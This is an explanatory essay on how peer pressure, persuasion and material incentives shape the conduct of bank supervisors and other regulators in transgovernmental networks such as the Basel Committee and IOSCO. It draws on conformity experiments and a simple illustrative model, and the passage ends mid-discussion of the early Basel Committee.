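# How professional peers influence regulators and diplomats across borders, and whether AI officials could form such a peer community

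## Officials who deal directly with foreign counterparts

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets global standards for bank regulation. A member country's head of banking supervision meets the same foreign colleagues there about three times a year. They compare problems at their banks, argue over drafts and agree by consensus on standards, such as how much of their owners' money banks must keep to absorb losses. Each then helps turn the standards into national rules at home. Under the Committee's charter (2018), its decisions have no legal force, so it relies on its members' commitment to put the standards into domestic law on time. The people who attend, such as deputy governors of central banks, are senior enough to commit their institutions. Members also undertake to serve global financial stability "and not solely national interests" when they take part in the Committee's work.

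Stock market regulators, competition authorities and environmental agencies have similar groups. One explanation for why officials carry out agreements that nobody can enforce is that they adjust their conduct to keep the respect of colleagues abroad who do the same work, even when those colleagues have not convinced, paid or threatened them. This explanation is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because the government institutes that test advanced AI models have formed an international network.

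### Where the idea came from

A transgovernmental network is a standing group in which officials of national agencies deal directly with foreign counterparts, usually without a treaty. In 1972 the Harvard economist Francis Bator told a committee of the US Congress that government departments routinely did business with their counterparts abroad. Practitioners already knew then that the older picture of diplomacy, in which a foreign ministry speaks for the whole country, was incomplete.

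In *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, the political scientists Keohane and Nye (1974) gave the name "transgovernmental relations" to direct dealings between parts of different governments that cabinets and chief executives do not control or closely guide. The definition excludes summits of presidents and delegates who read out instructions. Keohane and Nye thought that personal contacts among officials and quarrels inside governments both made such dealings easier. For example, an environment ministry that keeps losing to the trade ministry at home may find its best allies in other countries' environment ministries.

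Prominent theorists then mostly dropped the subject for security studies and relations between whole states, according to the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter's *Global Government Networks, Global Information Agencies, and Disaggregated Democracy* (2003). Financial regulators did much to revive interest in it. The Basel Committee, founded in 1974 without a treaty, divided the supervision of multinational banks between home and host countries, and in 1988 it issued capital standards that sharply affected the supply of credit in the largest economies.

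Slaughter (1997) argued in a magazine article that the state was "unbundling" into courts, agencies and legislatures, each with its own foreign connections. She later told the magazine strategy+business that she had been optimistic enough at the time to treat these networks as "a kind of panacea". Her book *A New World Order* (2004) was more careful, and defined a network as "a pattern of regular and purposive relations among like government units" working across borders. Since 1974, the emphasis has moved from loose control by superiors to regular contact among counterparts. An account of peer influence needs both, because officials have little standing to lose with counterparts they will never meet again, and peers can change little by influencing officials who cannot decide anything themselves.

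Much of the case material comes from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's 2002 study of securities, competition and environmental regulators. According to Slaughter's summary, he found that networks spread rules and whole institutional designs from stronger regulators to weaker ones, a process he called regulatory export. He also found that networks allow cooperation that would not otherwise happen.

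Informal cooperation has grown a good deal since. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count 27 informal intergovernmental organisations in 1990 and more than 140 in recent years, while the number of formal ones rose only from 320 to 340. These organisations operate at a higher level than networks of regulators, so the count shows the general trend, not the number of such networks.

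### What the networks do and what they lack

Slaughter sorts networks into three kinds by their main work, though most do some of all three. Some mainly exchange information, which includes training. US competition officials, for example, once spent six months teaching their counterparts in New Zealand. Others help with enforcement, as when a securities regulator needs the bank records of a suspected fraudster who keeps the money abroad. The third kind harmonises rules, as the Basel Committee does with bank capital.

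Three of them will serve as examples.

- The Basel Committee has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, by the count of Poland's financial supervisor, the KNF, in *International organizations*, and all of them are central banks or bank supervisors.
- The International Organization of Securities Commissions, or IOSCO, brings together the regulators of more than 95 percent of the world's securities markets, in some 130 jurisdictions.
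- The International Competition Network, which authorities from 14 jurisdictions launched in October 2001 according to the International Competition Network (2020), seeks agreement on good practice in competition law and makes no rules at all.

Regulators can get substantial help with enforcement from their foreign counterparts. In 2002, IOSCO members created an agreement for requesting information from one another. It had eight signatories in its first year. Two decades later it had 129, who made more than 5,500 requests in a single year, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. Regulators soon get a reputation for being slow if they delay answering these requests.

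Regulators built these bodies largely because governments had not built anything else. Verdier (2009) points out in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* that the first attempt at a worldwide competition regime failed with the Havana Charter of 1947. Later attempts to revive the idea also failed. Banks and securities markets stayed under national supervision even as their business crossed borders. In competition policy, the United States actively preferred a network because, Slaughter notes, it disagreed with important trading partners about the substance of the law and so had much to lose in treaty negotiations.

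These networks are convenient, but they lack the usual institutions of international law. *Informal Procedure, Hard and Soft, in International Administration* (Zaring, 2005) describes how regulators founded the Basel Committee and IOSCO themselves and run them under flexible bylaws. No court hears complaints against a member that ignores a standard, and the network cannot fine anyone. Slaughter writes that the Basel Committee's members can enforce their agreements only through mutual monitoring and peer pressure, "which they exert freely". Despite this informality, Zaring observes, regulators from the wealthiest countries play an outsized part in drafting the rules, and a small country may go along with them for reasons other than respect.

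Slaughter argues that such a weak body could still matter because its members have whatever legal powers their own countries give them. Officials in the network can only inform, argue with and socialise one another, but a banking supervisor who returns from Basel with a changed view of bank capital can put that view into a regulation and penalise banks that break it. Explaining the network's influence therefore requires explaining how the meetings affect the officials who attend.

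### Three ways to move a supervisor

A capital rule sets the minimum share of a bank's loans and other assets that must be funded with its owners' money. A higher minimum lets the bank absorb larger losses before it fails, but bankers usually resist it because it tends to lower the rate of return on their shareholders' money. Suppose a supervisor raises her country's minimum from 8 to 10 percent after two years of meetings with foreign colleagues. She could have done so for any of three reasons.

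She may have responded to material inducement, which means changing conduct because of expected gains or losses. A large neighbouring country has announced that it will only admit branches of banks that meet the 10 percent minimum, and her two biggest banks earn a third of their profits there. She raises the minimum to protect that business. If the neighbour dropped its condition, she would have no reason to keep the new rule.

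A bank supervisor may have adopted a higher capital minimum because her colleagues persuaded her, meaning that she weighed the case for it and accepted it. They showed her figures from past banking crises in which banks with 8 percent capital ran out. She checked the figures against her own banks and concluded that the old minimum was too low. She would keep the new rule even if every colleague abandoned it, but she would reconsider if somebody found a serious error in the figures.

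Or she may have undergone acculturation, which means changing her conduct under pressure to fit in with a group she identifies with, without being convinced on the merits. She has seen the same figures and still thinks 8 percent is enough for her country's low-risk mortgage banks. Nobody has threatened her banks or offered them anything. But everyone else at the table has moved to 10 percent, the group regards that as what a serious supervisor does, and she does not want the others to think she is lax. The 10 percent minimum has become a peer norm, conduct that members of the group expect of one another. If the group came to regard 8 percent as respectable again, she would probably go back to it. Her wish for respect may be enough to change her conduct even if nobody at the table criticizes her.

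The three cases look the same from outside because in each one a country joins a network and its capital rule later matches the other members' rules. A fourth possibility is a selection effect, in which the official favoured strict rules all along and her government sent her to Basel for that reason. Similar rules among the members of a network are therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism. Better evidence would show what happens when the market threat disappears, when the argument fails, or when the official moves to a different group of peers.

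Real cases will mix material inducement, persuasion and acculturation. Professional standing, the respect an official has among colleagues in the same line of work, can lead to a well-paid post at an international organisation, and an official who seeks respect for the sake of the post is responding to material inducement. People also listen more carefully to colleagues they admire, so a wish for standing can lead to real persuasion. The distinction is still useful because each way of influencing an official has different requirements. Inducement requires a large market or a budget, persuasion requires good evidence, and acculturation requires a group whose opinion the official cares about.

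### From persuasion to acculturation

The early literature on networks emphasized persuasion. In Raustiala's cases, US agencies taught their foreign counterparts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) trained hundreds of foreign regulators a year, and one securities regulator told Raustiala that its networking spread the "regulatory gospel" of American securities law. Material interests also mattered. The SEC wanted foreign partners with compatible laws because such partners extended its own reach. Raustiala also drew on the economic concept of network effects, in which a set of rules becomes more useful to each country as more countries adopt it. Many of those trained had asked for the training because they were setting up regulators from scratch and wanted a model. It is hard to tell from such cases how much anyone's mind changed.

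Slaughter's mechanism was broader than persuasion, although she too wrote of officials who act once they are "convinced". She listed socialization, the process by which a person takes on a group's norms, among the tools of networks. Her working description of it comes close to acculturation. She wrote that a socialized person may want something intensely but not pursue it because others would disapprove. She added that socialization can also shape what people want. But most of this discussion is in the part of her book on what networks could become, and she conceded that she could not systematically support her claims about their impact. She generalised from clusters of examples and left the testing to others.

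*How to Influence States*, by the legal scholars Goodman and Jinks (2004), argues that acculturation is a distinct social process and that treaties and institutions meant to use it should be designed differently. In their view, scholars of human rights law had considered almost nothing but coercion (which corresponds to material inducement) and persuasion, although neither could work well in that field. One design question they reopened was whether membership should be conditional. Entry conditions help if outsiders comply in order to get in, and Slaughter favoured something like this because she thought membership confers status. But if people change because they belong, strict conditions keep out the officials whom the group might have influenced.

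Goodman and Jinks were explaining the behaviour of states. Applying their theory to individual officials makes the psychology more believable, since a supervisor, unlike a country, can literally be embarrassed in front of colleagues. But it also raises a problem that did not arise in the same form for states. A supervisor's conduct may change without any change in national policy, whereas a change in a state's conduct is by definition a change in its policy.

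### What has to hold for peers to change policy

The claim that professional peers influence governments is therefore a chain of four claims:

1. The official cares what foreign colleagues think.
2. Those colleagues share a norm on the matter at hand.
3. The official acts differently because of it.
4. The difference reaches national policy.

Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A supervisor whose next job depends entirely on the finance minister may enjoy the meetings in Basel but give no weight to her peers' opinions. If half of her colleagues think 8 percent is adequate, she can keep her rule and still have plenty of peers who agree with her. The norm's content matters too, because a group that admired light regulation would push her towards weaker rules in the same way. She may also change only what is easy to change, praising 10 percent abroad but drafting the same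 regulation as before at home.

Because all four claims must hold, moderate confidence in each justifies rather little confidence in the whole. To use made-up numbers, if each claim held in 70% of the cases in which the earlier ones held, peers would change policy in about one case in four. This is a reason to be careful with evidence that covers only some of the claims. For example, a survey in which officials reported that they valued their foreign colleagues' respect would be evidence about the first claim but not the other three.

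Whether a change in the official's conduct affects policy depends mostly on people who did not attend the meetings with foreign counterparts. For the supervisor, these are her domestic principals: the ministers, legislators and agency heads who instruct her and can overrule or replace her. If the law lets her agency set the capital minimum by itself, the decision falls within her delegated discretion, which covers decisions she may make without further approval, and her change of conduct is a change of policy. If a statute sets the minimum, she can only recommend a change. Such domestic constraints are one reason Verdier urges more caution about networks than their advocates have shown.

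## How concern for standing changes an official's conduct

Two of the four claims behind peer influence are that an official cares what foreign colleagues think and that she acts differently because of it. The supervisor who raised her capital minimum while still thinking the old one adequate did so because she did not want to look lax. She may have dreaded a colleague's remark at the next meeting, or enjoyed being one of a group of serious supervisors. She may also have disliked thinking of herself as careless, even if nobody would ever find out.

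### Pressure from within and from the group

Goodman and Jinks divide the pressures behind acculturation into cognitive ones, which arise in the person's own mind, and social ones, which other people apply.

One cognitive pressure is discomfort at breaking with one's role. A supervisor who thinks of herself as the person who keeps banks safe will feel uneasy signing a rule that other supervisors regard as weak. Psychologists call this unease cognitive dissonance. She can relieve it by tightening the rule or by deciding that her country is a special case, so the discomfort does not always push her towards the peer norm.

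The other cognitive pressure is the comfort of belonging. Perhaps only a handful of people in her country understand bank capital in detail, and her foreign colleagues are the ones who can tell whether she does her job well. Conforming lets her keep feeling that she belongs among them.

Colleagues can shame an official by criticizing her rule in front of their peers, or shun her by leaving her out of the informal conversations where members work out drafts. They can also show approval publicly, for instance by citing her rule as a model and asking her to explain it to newer members.

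Shaming and approval only affect conduct that peers can see, while the cognitive pressures also affect conduct they can't see. A supervisor who mainly fears criticism therefore has reason to apply the peer norm only in the published rule, while one who cares mainly about her self-image will also apply it in confidential decisions about individual banks.

In *International Law and State Socialization* (2005), a reply to two critics, Goodman and Jinks argue that officials under these pressures still act with some thought. People try to avoid embarrassment and unease, though they do not weigh them precisely. The officials do not consider whether the norm is right or what they would materially gain or lose by following it. Goodman and Jinks expect more conformity when the group matters more to the person, when the person is more exposed to it, and when it is larger.

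One critic, the legal scholar Alvarez (2005), had complained in *Do States Socialize?* that the original theory was "pop psychology without people" because it said little about who felt the pressure. Goodman and Jinks conceded that states as such are not socialized and that a state's conduct reflects what happens to particular individuals. They did not specify which individuals matter or under what conditions.

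### Praise and disapproval as rewards in themselves

The theory depends on praise affecting people who gain nothing else from it. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in 2001 that praise does affect them, and Goodman and Jinks built on his argument. *Status as a Reward*, by the legal scholar Johnstone (2021), lists the three reasons Johnston gave for seeking status. Status can bring material rewards. It can improve a person's reputation, which makes others more willing to trust and cooperate with them. It can also be a good in itself, because public praise supports people's self-worth. Disapproval is likewise a penalty in itself, apart from any material loss that may follow.

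A securities regulator who answers foreign requests promptly so that others will answer hers is looking after her reputation in the second sense. If she is just as prompt with a counterpart she will never need anything from, because she wants that counterpart to think well of her, she is acting on the third motive. Johnston looked for signs of this third motive in China's conduct in arms control.

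The third motive depends on whose approval an official values, which in Johnston's account follows from how she sees herself. An official who thinks of herself as a technical expert wants the approval of other experts more than her minister's. Some people and states seek approval from more than one group. Johnstone cites work by Courtney Fung on China, which sees itself as both a great power and a leading member of the Global South and seeks approval from both groups. A supervisor from a middle-income country could similarly want the respect of colleagues in Basel and of supervisors in her own region, who may think Basel's standards too costly for their banks.

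Johnstone also suggests, as a conjecture for research to test, that shaming has more force when a state breaks a binding legal rule than when it departs from a non-binding one, and that praise may have more force when the rule is non-binding. If so, regulators' networks, whose standards mostly lack legal force, should gain more from praising good performers than from criticizing poor ones.

### What the conformity experiments found

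The best-known evidence that people give way to a group that offers no argument, payment or threat comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the main experiment in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), seven to nine male college students took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The wrong lines were off by at least three-quarters of an inch, and people judging alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student sat near the end of the group, so he heard most of the others' answers before giving his own.

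Asch put 123 students in this position. They followed the majority's wrong judgment in 36.8 percent of their answers in those 12 rounds. About a quarter never followed it, and a few did nearly every time.

Asch interviewed the students afterwards. Some of those who gave way had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Some had not wanted to spoil the results. Others suspected that the majority were copying the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. And some took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect that they had to hide. The first group had changed their minds, though the only reason they had been given was that others disagreed. The rest conformed for reasons closer to acculturation. Some other students came to believe that the majority was right but still reported what they saw, because they thought it their duty.

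All the students who yielded underestimated how often they did. If officials do the same, their interviews and memoirs will tend to understate how much peer pressure affected them.

Asch also varied the size of the majority. Students erred 3.6 percent of the time with one opponent, 13.6 percent with two and 31.8 percent with three. Beyond three, the error rate hardly rose, and with 15 opponents it was 31.2 percent. Unanimity made a much larger difference. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. If this partner joined the majority after six rounds, the student's errors jumped to about the level of students who had faced a united group throughout. If the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less.

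Researchers repeated Asch's experiment over the next forty years. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. It measured how far group pressure raised the number of errors above the number people made alone, and divided this by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the participants under pressure differed from one another. The average was 0.92, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. Participants conformed on 29 percent of the rounds in which the majority was wrong, with a range from 0 to 60 percent across experiments. The average was 25 percent in the repetitions that closely followed Asch's procedure, so his own result was relatively high.

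Conformity in the American experiments fell steadily from the early 1950s. Across countries, conformity was higher where surveys find that people put their group's goals before their own. Culture predicted the results better than any feature of the experiments, including the size of the majority.

Franzen and Mader (2023) found the effect again in *The power of social influence*. They recruited 210people on the University of Bern campus and placed each of them with five people who were secretly working for the researchers. Participants gave wrong answers 33 percent of the time. On political questions, such as whether the Swiss federal government should have more power, they conformed 38 percent of the time.

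### How far students judging lines resemble officials

Only 15 of the 133 experiments in Bond and Smith's analysis used people other than students, and these people conformed about as much as the students did. This is some weak evidence that the findings apply beyond students, but none of these people had the experience or responsibilities of a senior regulator.

A bigger difference is that Asch's students answered to nobody, whereas a supervisor who votes with her peers in Basel has to explain her vote to a minister at home. The students' only reason to disagree with the group was what they saw. The experiments therefore show that people want to fit in, but not how much of that wish remains when they have been told to do otherwise.

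Regulators' questions are also much harder than matching lines. In the American experiments, Bond and Smith found more conformity when the right answer was less obvious. This suggests that officials would conform more than the students did, but partly for a different reason. When 20 competent colleagues disagree with an official on a hard question, their disagreement is real evidence that she is wrong, and if she changes her position for that reason, she is closer to being persuaded than to fitting in.

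Money has a similarly mixed effect. In Bern, paying people for correct answers reduced errors from 33 to 25 percent, so most of the conformity remained. Franzen and Mader review earlier experiments that gave conflicting results. In one, by Baron and colleagues, the chance of winning $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy and raised it when the task was hard. The study had only 90 participants across four conditions, but the pattern makes sense, because people who badly want to be right on a hard question have more reason to trust the group.

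Officials also know their colleagues and expect to see them again, while most of the students faced strangers. There is only weak evidence that this would make officials conform much more. Bond and Smith found that participants in the American studies conformed about as much to strangers as to friends or acquaintances. Gerard and Rotter (1961) led some participants to expect a further task with the same group, which made a negligible difference to conformity. In Japan, however, Williams and Sogon (1984) found far more conformity among friends.

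Whether participants saw the majority as people like themselves mattered more. In the American experiments, participants conformed less when the majority belonged to a group they did not identify with. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 experiment by Ušto and colleagues, with political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, that suggests the same effect. A supervisor's response to her foreign counterparts may likewise depend on whether she thinks of them as fellow supervisors or as foreigners.

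The results on private answers are hard to reconcile with any theory based on fear of disapproval. In 14 of the experiments that Bond and Smith collected, participants believed that the majority would not learn their answers. If people conform to avoid embarrassment, these participants should have conformed less, but there was no significant difference. The method may be at fault. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (2018) points out that researchers had compared different people in the public and private conditions, which makes real differences harder to detect. Asking one person to answer in private while everyone else speaks aloud may also affect the result. Still, some of what looks like a wish for approval in these experiments may be doubt about one's own judgment.

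The experiments are good evidence that social pressure alone can change what ordinary people say in public, and that the effect is moderate in size and varies greatly between individuals. They also suggest that open dissent within a network weakens the pressure on every member. They don't measure how much such pressure would change a regulator's position on capital requirements.

### A simple model of the official's choice

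A small model makes it easier to keep the motives apart. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, and its numbers are invented. Take a supervisor whose ministry wants to keep the capital minimum at 8 percent, while his foreign peers expect 10 percent. Put the possible rules on a scale on which 0 stands for 8 percent and 10 stands for 10 percent. The supervisor chooses the point x that makes this sum as small as possible:

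a(x − d)² + s(x − n)² + b(x − p)²

Here d is the domestic instruction, n is the peer norm and p is the supervisor's own view. The weights a, s and b measure how much he minds departing from each, so s is his concern for standing. Because the gaps are squared, a departure twice as large bothers him four times as much.

At the best choice, a small step in either direction brings no improvement. In terms of calculus, the derivative of the sum is zero there, which means that a(x − d) + s(x − n) + b(x − p) = 0. Solving for x gives

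x* = (ad + sn + bp) / (a + s + b)

This is a weighted average of what the ministry wants, what the peers expect and what he himself thinks right.

Suppose d = 0, n = 10 and p = 2, so he privately thinks a small increase would be sensible. Let a = 3 and b = 1, so he minds defying the ministry three times as much as acting against his own view. With a mild concern for standing, s = 1, he chooses (0 + 10 + 2) / 5 = 2.4. The table shows his choice when his concern for standing or his own view changes.

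| Situation | s | p | x* | Capital minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the network, mild concern for standing | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 8.5% |
| In the network, strong concern for standing | 3 | 2 | 4.6 | 8.9% |
| In the network, mild concern, persuaded by peers | 1 | 8 | 3.6 | 8.7% |
| After leaving, never persuaded | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 8.1% |
| After leaving, persuaded | 0 | 8 | 2.0 | 8.4% |

Persuasion changes p, the supervisor's own view, while acculturation works through s and leaves p unchanged. While he belongs to the network, an observer who sees only his rule cannot tell which has happened, because a persuaded supervisor with s = 1 chooses 3.6 and so does an unpersuaded one whose s is a little under 2. Once they leave and the group's approval no longer matters to them, the persuaded supervisor chooses 2 and the unpersuaded one 0.5.

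Persuasion alone also has little effect in this example. Even if the supervisor came to agree completely with his peers (p = 10), he would choose only 2.5 after leaving, because the ministry's instruction weighs three times as much as his own opinion. An official given more discretion would have a lower a, so both his beliefs and his concern for standing would matter more.

Material inducements can affect the supervisor's conduct in two ways. A threat to the banks' foreign business may lead the ministry to change its instruction, which changes d. The hope of a post abroad pulls the supervisor towards n, as concern for standing does, so it would appear as a higher s.

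The model leaves out how peers form their opinions. *A Theory of Conformity* (1994), by the economist B. Douglas Bernheim, addresses this. It assumes that people want others to think well of their underlying preferences, which others can only infer from their conduct. Even a small departure from the norm can then seriously damage a person's standing, because it reveals something about their preferences. If people care enough about esteem, many with quite different preferences choose exactly the same conduct, while those with extreme preferences refuse to conform. The weighted average above never produces this clustering, because it attaches almost no penalty to slightly missing the norm. Bernheim's theory fits regulation better wherever a standard has a sharp threshold. If a country sets its minimum at 9.8 percent when the standard is 10, its peers will wonder why, because it has failed to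 meet the standard.

### Is standing only career interest in disguise?

A sceptic can accept all this and argue that officials want respect because it benefits them and their countries. Well-regarded supervisors get invitations, promotions and jobs abroad, and their countries are taken more seriously in the next negotiation. On this view, acculturation is delayed material inducement and doesn't need to be treated as a separate mechanism.

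Goodman and Jinks reply that acculturation covers only disapproval that affects the official directly, apart from any later material loss. That distinction does not show that such cases are common. For evidence, they argue that threats, payments and persuasion cannot explain why countries with very different needs have adopted such similar laws and institutions in education, human rights and environmental protection. This argument requires ruling out the other possible explanations, and selection effects or copying to save effort could explain some of the similarity.

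Alvarez disagrees with Goodman and Jinks about one historical case, and their dispute shows how hard it is to tell the motives apart. Both sides used the legal historian Brian Simpson's study of Britain and the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty that made genocide an international crime. British officials disliked the draft and considered not voting for it. The attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, then warned the foreign secretary that Britain would find itself in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa. Britain voted in favour but did not ratify the treaty until 1970.

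Goodman and Jinks think the British government acted here because it did not want to be the odd one out. Nobody had threatened Britain, and the officials who worried about embarrassment were not discussing whether the ban on genocide was right. Alvarez notes that the officials stressed specific advantages and drawbacks. He doubts that they saw themselves as conformists and thinks most would have said they were serving Britain's interests. The documents give some support to both readings. Shawcross feared criticism at home as well as abroad, and a 1952 memorandum warned that staying out would give the Communists useful propaganda, which would be a strategic loss as well as an embarrassment.

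The dispute between two British ministries is perhaps more informative. The Foreign Office, whose staff dealt with other governments every day, worried about British prestige and pressed for ratification. The Home Office worried about Parliament and extradition requests, and delayed ratification for years. This fits the idea that s is higher for people who often meet foreign counterparts. But protecting Britain's reputation was also part of a diplomat's job, so Foreign Office staff had a professional reason to press for ratification, whatever they felt personally.

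Alvarez suspects that officials simply conform only in routine decisions and will weigh the merits and costs of anything expensive. He finds pure conformity most plausible where states only need to coordinate, for example on a common format for reports, and less plausible where each would gain by cheating. That seems right as a matter of degree. In the model, a costly measure is one on which the ministry insists strongly, so a is high and the same concern for standing moves the official less.

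Motives can also change. Johnstone gives the example of countries that apply to join the European Union for economic reasons and later value membership for its own sake. Similarly, an official might first attend a network's meetings for the reasons the sceptic gives, but follow its norms five years later for different reasons.

Several observations would help to separate the explanations in a particular case:

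- An official close to retirement, who does not want another job, has little to gain professionally from foreign colleagues. If she conforms as much as a younger official in the same post, career interest is a poor explanation. In the model, suppose that s = 3 and that two of the three units come from career hopes. When those hopes disappear, x* falls from 4.6 to 2.4. If all three came from career hopes, it would fall to 0.5.
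- Some countries have large markets but supervisors whom few colleagues admire, and some small countries have supervisors with excellent reputations. Material inducement predicts that officials will follow the large market, and acculturation that they will follow the admired colleagues.
- Peers sometimes change a norm without new evidence, for instance after a change of leadership in the group. Acculturated officials will tend to follow the group, and persuaded ones will not.
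- Officials also make decisions that no foreign colleague will ever see. Somebody who accepts the norm on its merits will apply it there too. So will somebody for whom it has become part of her idea of the job, which means that this test is better at detecting fear of criticism than at detecting acculturation in general.
- An official may move to a domestic post outside the network, and her conduct should then slip back less if she had been persuaded. The new post may come with different instructions, however, and a researcher has to allow for those.

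None of these is decisive alone, so the best evidence would combine them. For example, it would show that officials with no career at stake follow admired but powerless colleagues and return to their earlier conduct when they leave.

### Agreeing in public and disagreeing in private

Goodman and Jinks most often detect acculturation by looking for conformity without belief. An official who adopts a norm in public but still rejects it in private has probably not been persuaded. But someone who has responded to a bribe or a threat will also conform without believing, so the pattern is good evidence for acculturation only if the researcher has separately ruled out material reasons.

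Governments commonly ratify human rights treaties and adopt constitutions full of rights, then treat their citizens much as before. They conform only where outsiders are watching. A bank supervisor could do the same by announcing a 10 percent capital minimum and then letting banks count doubtful assets towards it. Her peers would see the 10 percent figure, but they would have to examine the rules carefully to learn that doubtful assets counted.

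Goodman and Jinks define acculturation as a process that can end in complete acceptance as well as in this shallow result. Many officials never examine a norm, because it is simply what modern regulators do. If asked in private, they would defend it sincerely.

Outward conformity can also turn into belief. People feel uncomfortable when they keep saying things in public that they do not believe, and one way to end the discomfort is to start believing them. In the model, p drifts towards x. If the supervisor with s = 3 came to believe in exactly what he did, his view and his conduct would both settle at 5. After leaving the network he would choose 1.25, which lies between the 0.5 of the unpersuaded official and the 2 of the persuaded one. Evidence that former members keep some of the norm would therefore not prove that argument convinced them. Researchers would need to ask the same officials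 about their beliefs repeatedly over time.

An experiment suggests that group discussion can change stated political opinions more than reading does. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018), Mallinson and Hatemi asked 58 people for their opinion on a local political issue. Of those who then discussed it in a group for 30 to 45 minutes, 38 percent changed their opinion, compared with 8 percent of those who only read information contradicting theirs. The sample was small, and the discussions involved arguments as well as pressure, so conformity cannot account for the whole difference.

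An official who never comes to believe in the norm may still find it hard to support it only in words. Goodman and Jinks call this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", a phrase they borrow from the social theorist Jon Elster. Once a supervisor has praised a strict capital standard in public, journalists, legislators and her own staff can hold her to it. Her statement also makes the standard look more popular than it is, which adds to the pressure on the remaining doubters.

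A government may at first earn its peers' respect just by signing a treaty, but when they notice that signatures change little, they begin to expect legislation, and later results. Goodman and Jinks cite a 2005 study by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, but have doubts about how it measured abuses. In that study, insincere ratifications set off social pressures that improved human rights practice in the long run. The same could happen in a network of supervisors, provided its members can find out what their colleagues do at home.

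## What turns a group of officials into a peer community

In a peer community, officials from several countries know one another, share standards of good work and care about one another's judgement. A supervisor worries about her standing among foreign colleagues only if she values their opinion and knows what they expect of her. Many international meetings don't build such relationships, because delegates read out a statement, fly home and are replaced the next year. Theory and case histories suggest six conditions that help to create a peer community, but there are too few case histories to say which matters most.

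### The conditions

Restricting entry to a group means its members can judge one another's work. If only senior bank supervisors attend, any criticism comes from somebody who has faced the same decisions, and membership is itself a sign of competence. An official can easily dismiss what the others think if governments send whoever is free that week. But restricting entry also keeps out people who would have disagreed.

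The same people also have to keep meeting. A supervisor who promises in March to tighten a rule will feel awkward in October if the people she promised are there to ask about it. If half the delegates are new each time, fewer of them will remember the promise, and breaking it will hurt her standing less.

Officials who share training and technical language can see through each other's excuses. If a bank supervisor counts doubtful assets towards her 10 percent capital minimum, colleagues who define capital as she does will notice within minutes, while others will probably accept the excuse that her country is different.

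Members also need to agree on what counts as good work, because otherwise an official cannot tell what would earn their respect. Supervisors who are close friends may still put no pressure on anyone if half admire strict rules and half admire flexible ones.

Careers matter because an official who expects to stay in the profession, or to work abroad, has more reason to care what foreign colleagues think of her than one who will move to the transport ministry next year. Those career prospects also give her a material reason to conform, which makes it harder to judge her motives.

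Finally, members need some privacy from outsiders. A supervisor who says in public that one of her banks is weak may start a run on it, so in open meetings she will defend her country's record. Hlédik's *JVI Hosts High-Level Workshop for Central Bankers from CCA, Moldova and Mongolia* reports that senior central bankers from the Caucasus, Central Asia, Moldova and Mongolia were "particularly candid" at the workshop about their relations with governments and banks. Members must still be open with each other, because they cannot judge conduct they never hear about.

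Johnston also proposed that newcomers with few settled views on a subject should be easier to persuade than veterans. Economic theories of cooperation usually predict that small groups will do better, because their members can easily bargain and watch one another. Johnston agreed that small groups suit persuasion, which takes long conversations, but argued that praise and shame may work better in large groups because the audience is bigger. Asch's results give only limited support to the idea that a bigger audience matters, since conformity in his experiments hardly rose once the majority exceeded three. However, his students faced a room of strangers, while a delegate may care a good deal whether five or fifty colleagues hear that her country has fallen behind.

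### The early Basel Committee

The Basel Committee met only some of these conditions when it began. In *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, the historian Drach (2018) used central bank archives and 50 biographies to study the 127 people who attended between 1975 and 1987. The biographies overrepresent people who rose to senior positions, because they are easier to trace, and cover all the French delegates but almost none of the Japanese.

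Membership was limited to senior officials from twelve countries, each of which was supposed to send two. About half the members came from supervisory bodies or departments and half from the foreign exchange departments of central banks. Drach found only one woman among those who attended. The members were otherwise a mixed group. Some had been to Harvard, Oxford or Cambridge, but many lacked the usual background of their country's financial elite.

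Some countries kept their delegates much longer than others. Canada sent four people over the whole period, while Japan and the United States sent 22 each. If each country had filled exactly two seats throughout, Canadian delegates would have served an average of six and a half years, and Japanese and American delegates about 14 months. At roughly three meetings a year, that is about 20 meetings for a typical Canadian delegate and three or four for a typical Japanese or American one. Japan's ministry and central bank often moved staff between posts.

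The members had no common training, because no specific training in banking supervision existed at the time. Of the 34 whose education Drach could establish, 22 had studied law and 20 economics (some had studied both), and only three had a proven doctorate in economics. They had learned supervision on the job, and part of the Committee's work was to turn what they knew into a common body of knowledge. So a peer community can produce shared training as well as depend on it.

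The governors who set up the Committee wanted supervisors who hardly knew one another to exchange ideas, and did not expect it to harmonise anything. The chairman's dinners and occasional meetings outside Basel were meant to build trust. The Committee also worked in private, and did not publish its 1975 agreement on the duties of home and host supervisors, later known as the Concordat, until 1979.

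From 1979 the Committee also held a conference every two years for supervisors from about a hundred countries. The Committee's chairman, Peter Cooke, said in 1981 that it was worth occasionally giving a wide circle of supervisors a sense of belonging to a "family". This arrangement combined the two group sizes in Johnston's argument, a small group for detailed discussion and a large audience for its conclusions.

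A rule about subsidiaries shows how a peer norm formed there. Until the late 1970s, many supervisors looked at a bank without counting the companies it owned abroad. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has assets of 100 and 8 of its owners' money, so it reports a capital ratio of 8 percent. Its assets include a stake of 3 in a foreign subsidiary, which uses that 3 to support assets of 60. Counted together, the group has assets of 157 (the bank's other 97 plus the subsidiary's 60) and still only 8 of the owners' money, so its true ratio is about 5 percent. Counting the whole group this way is called consolidation.

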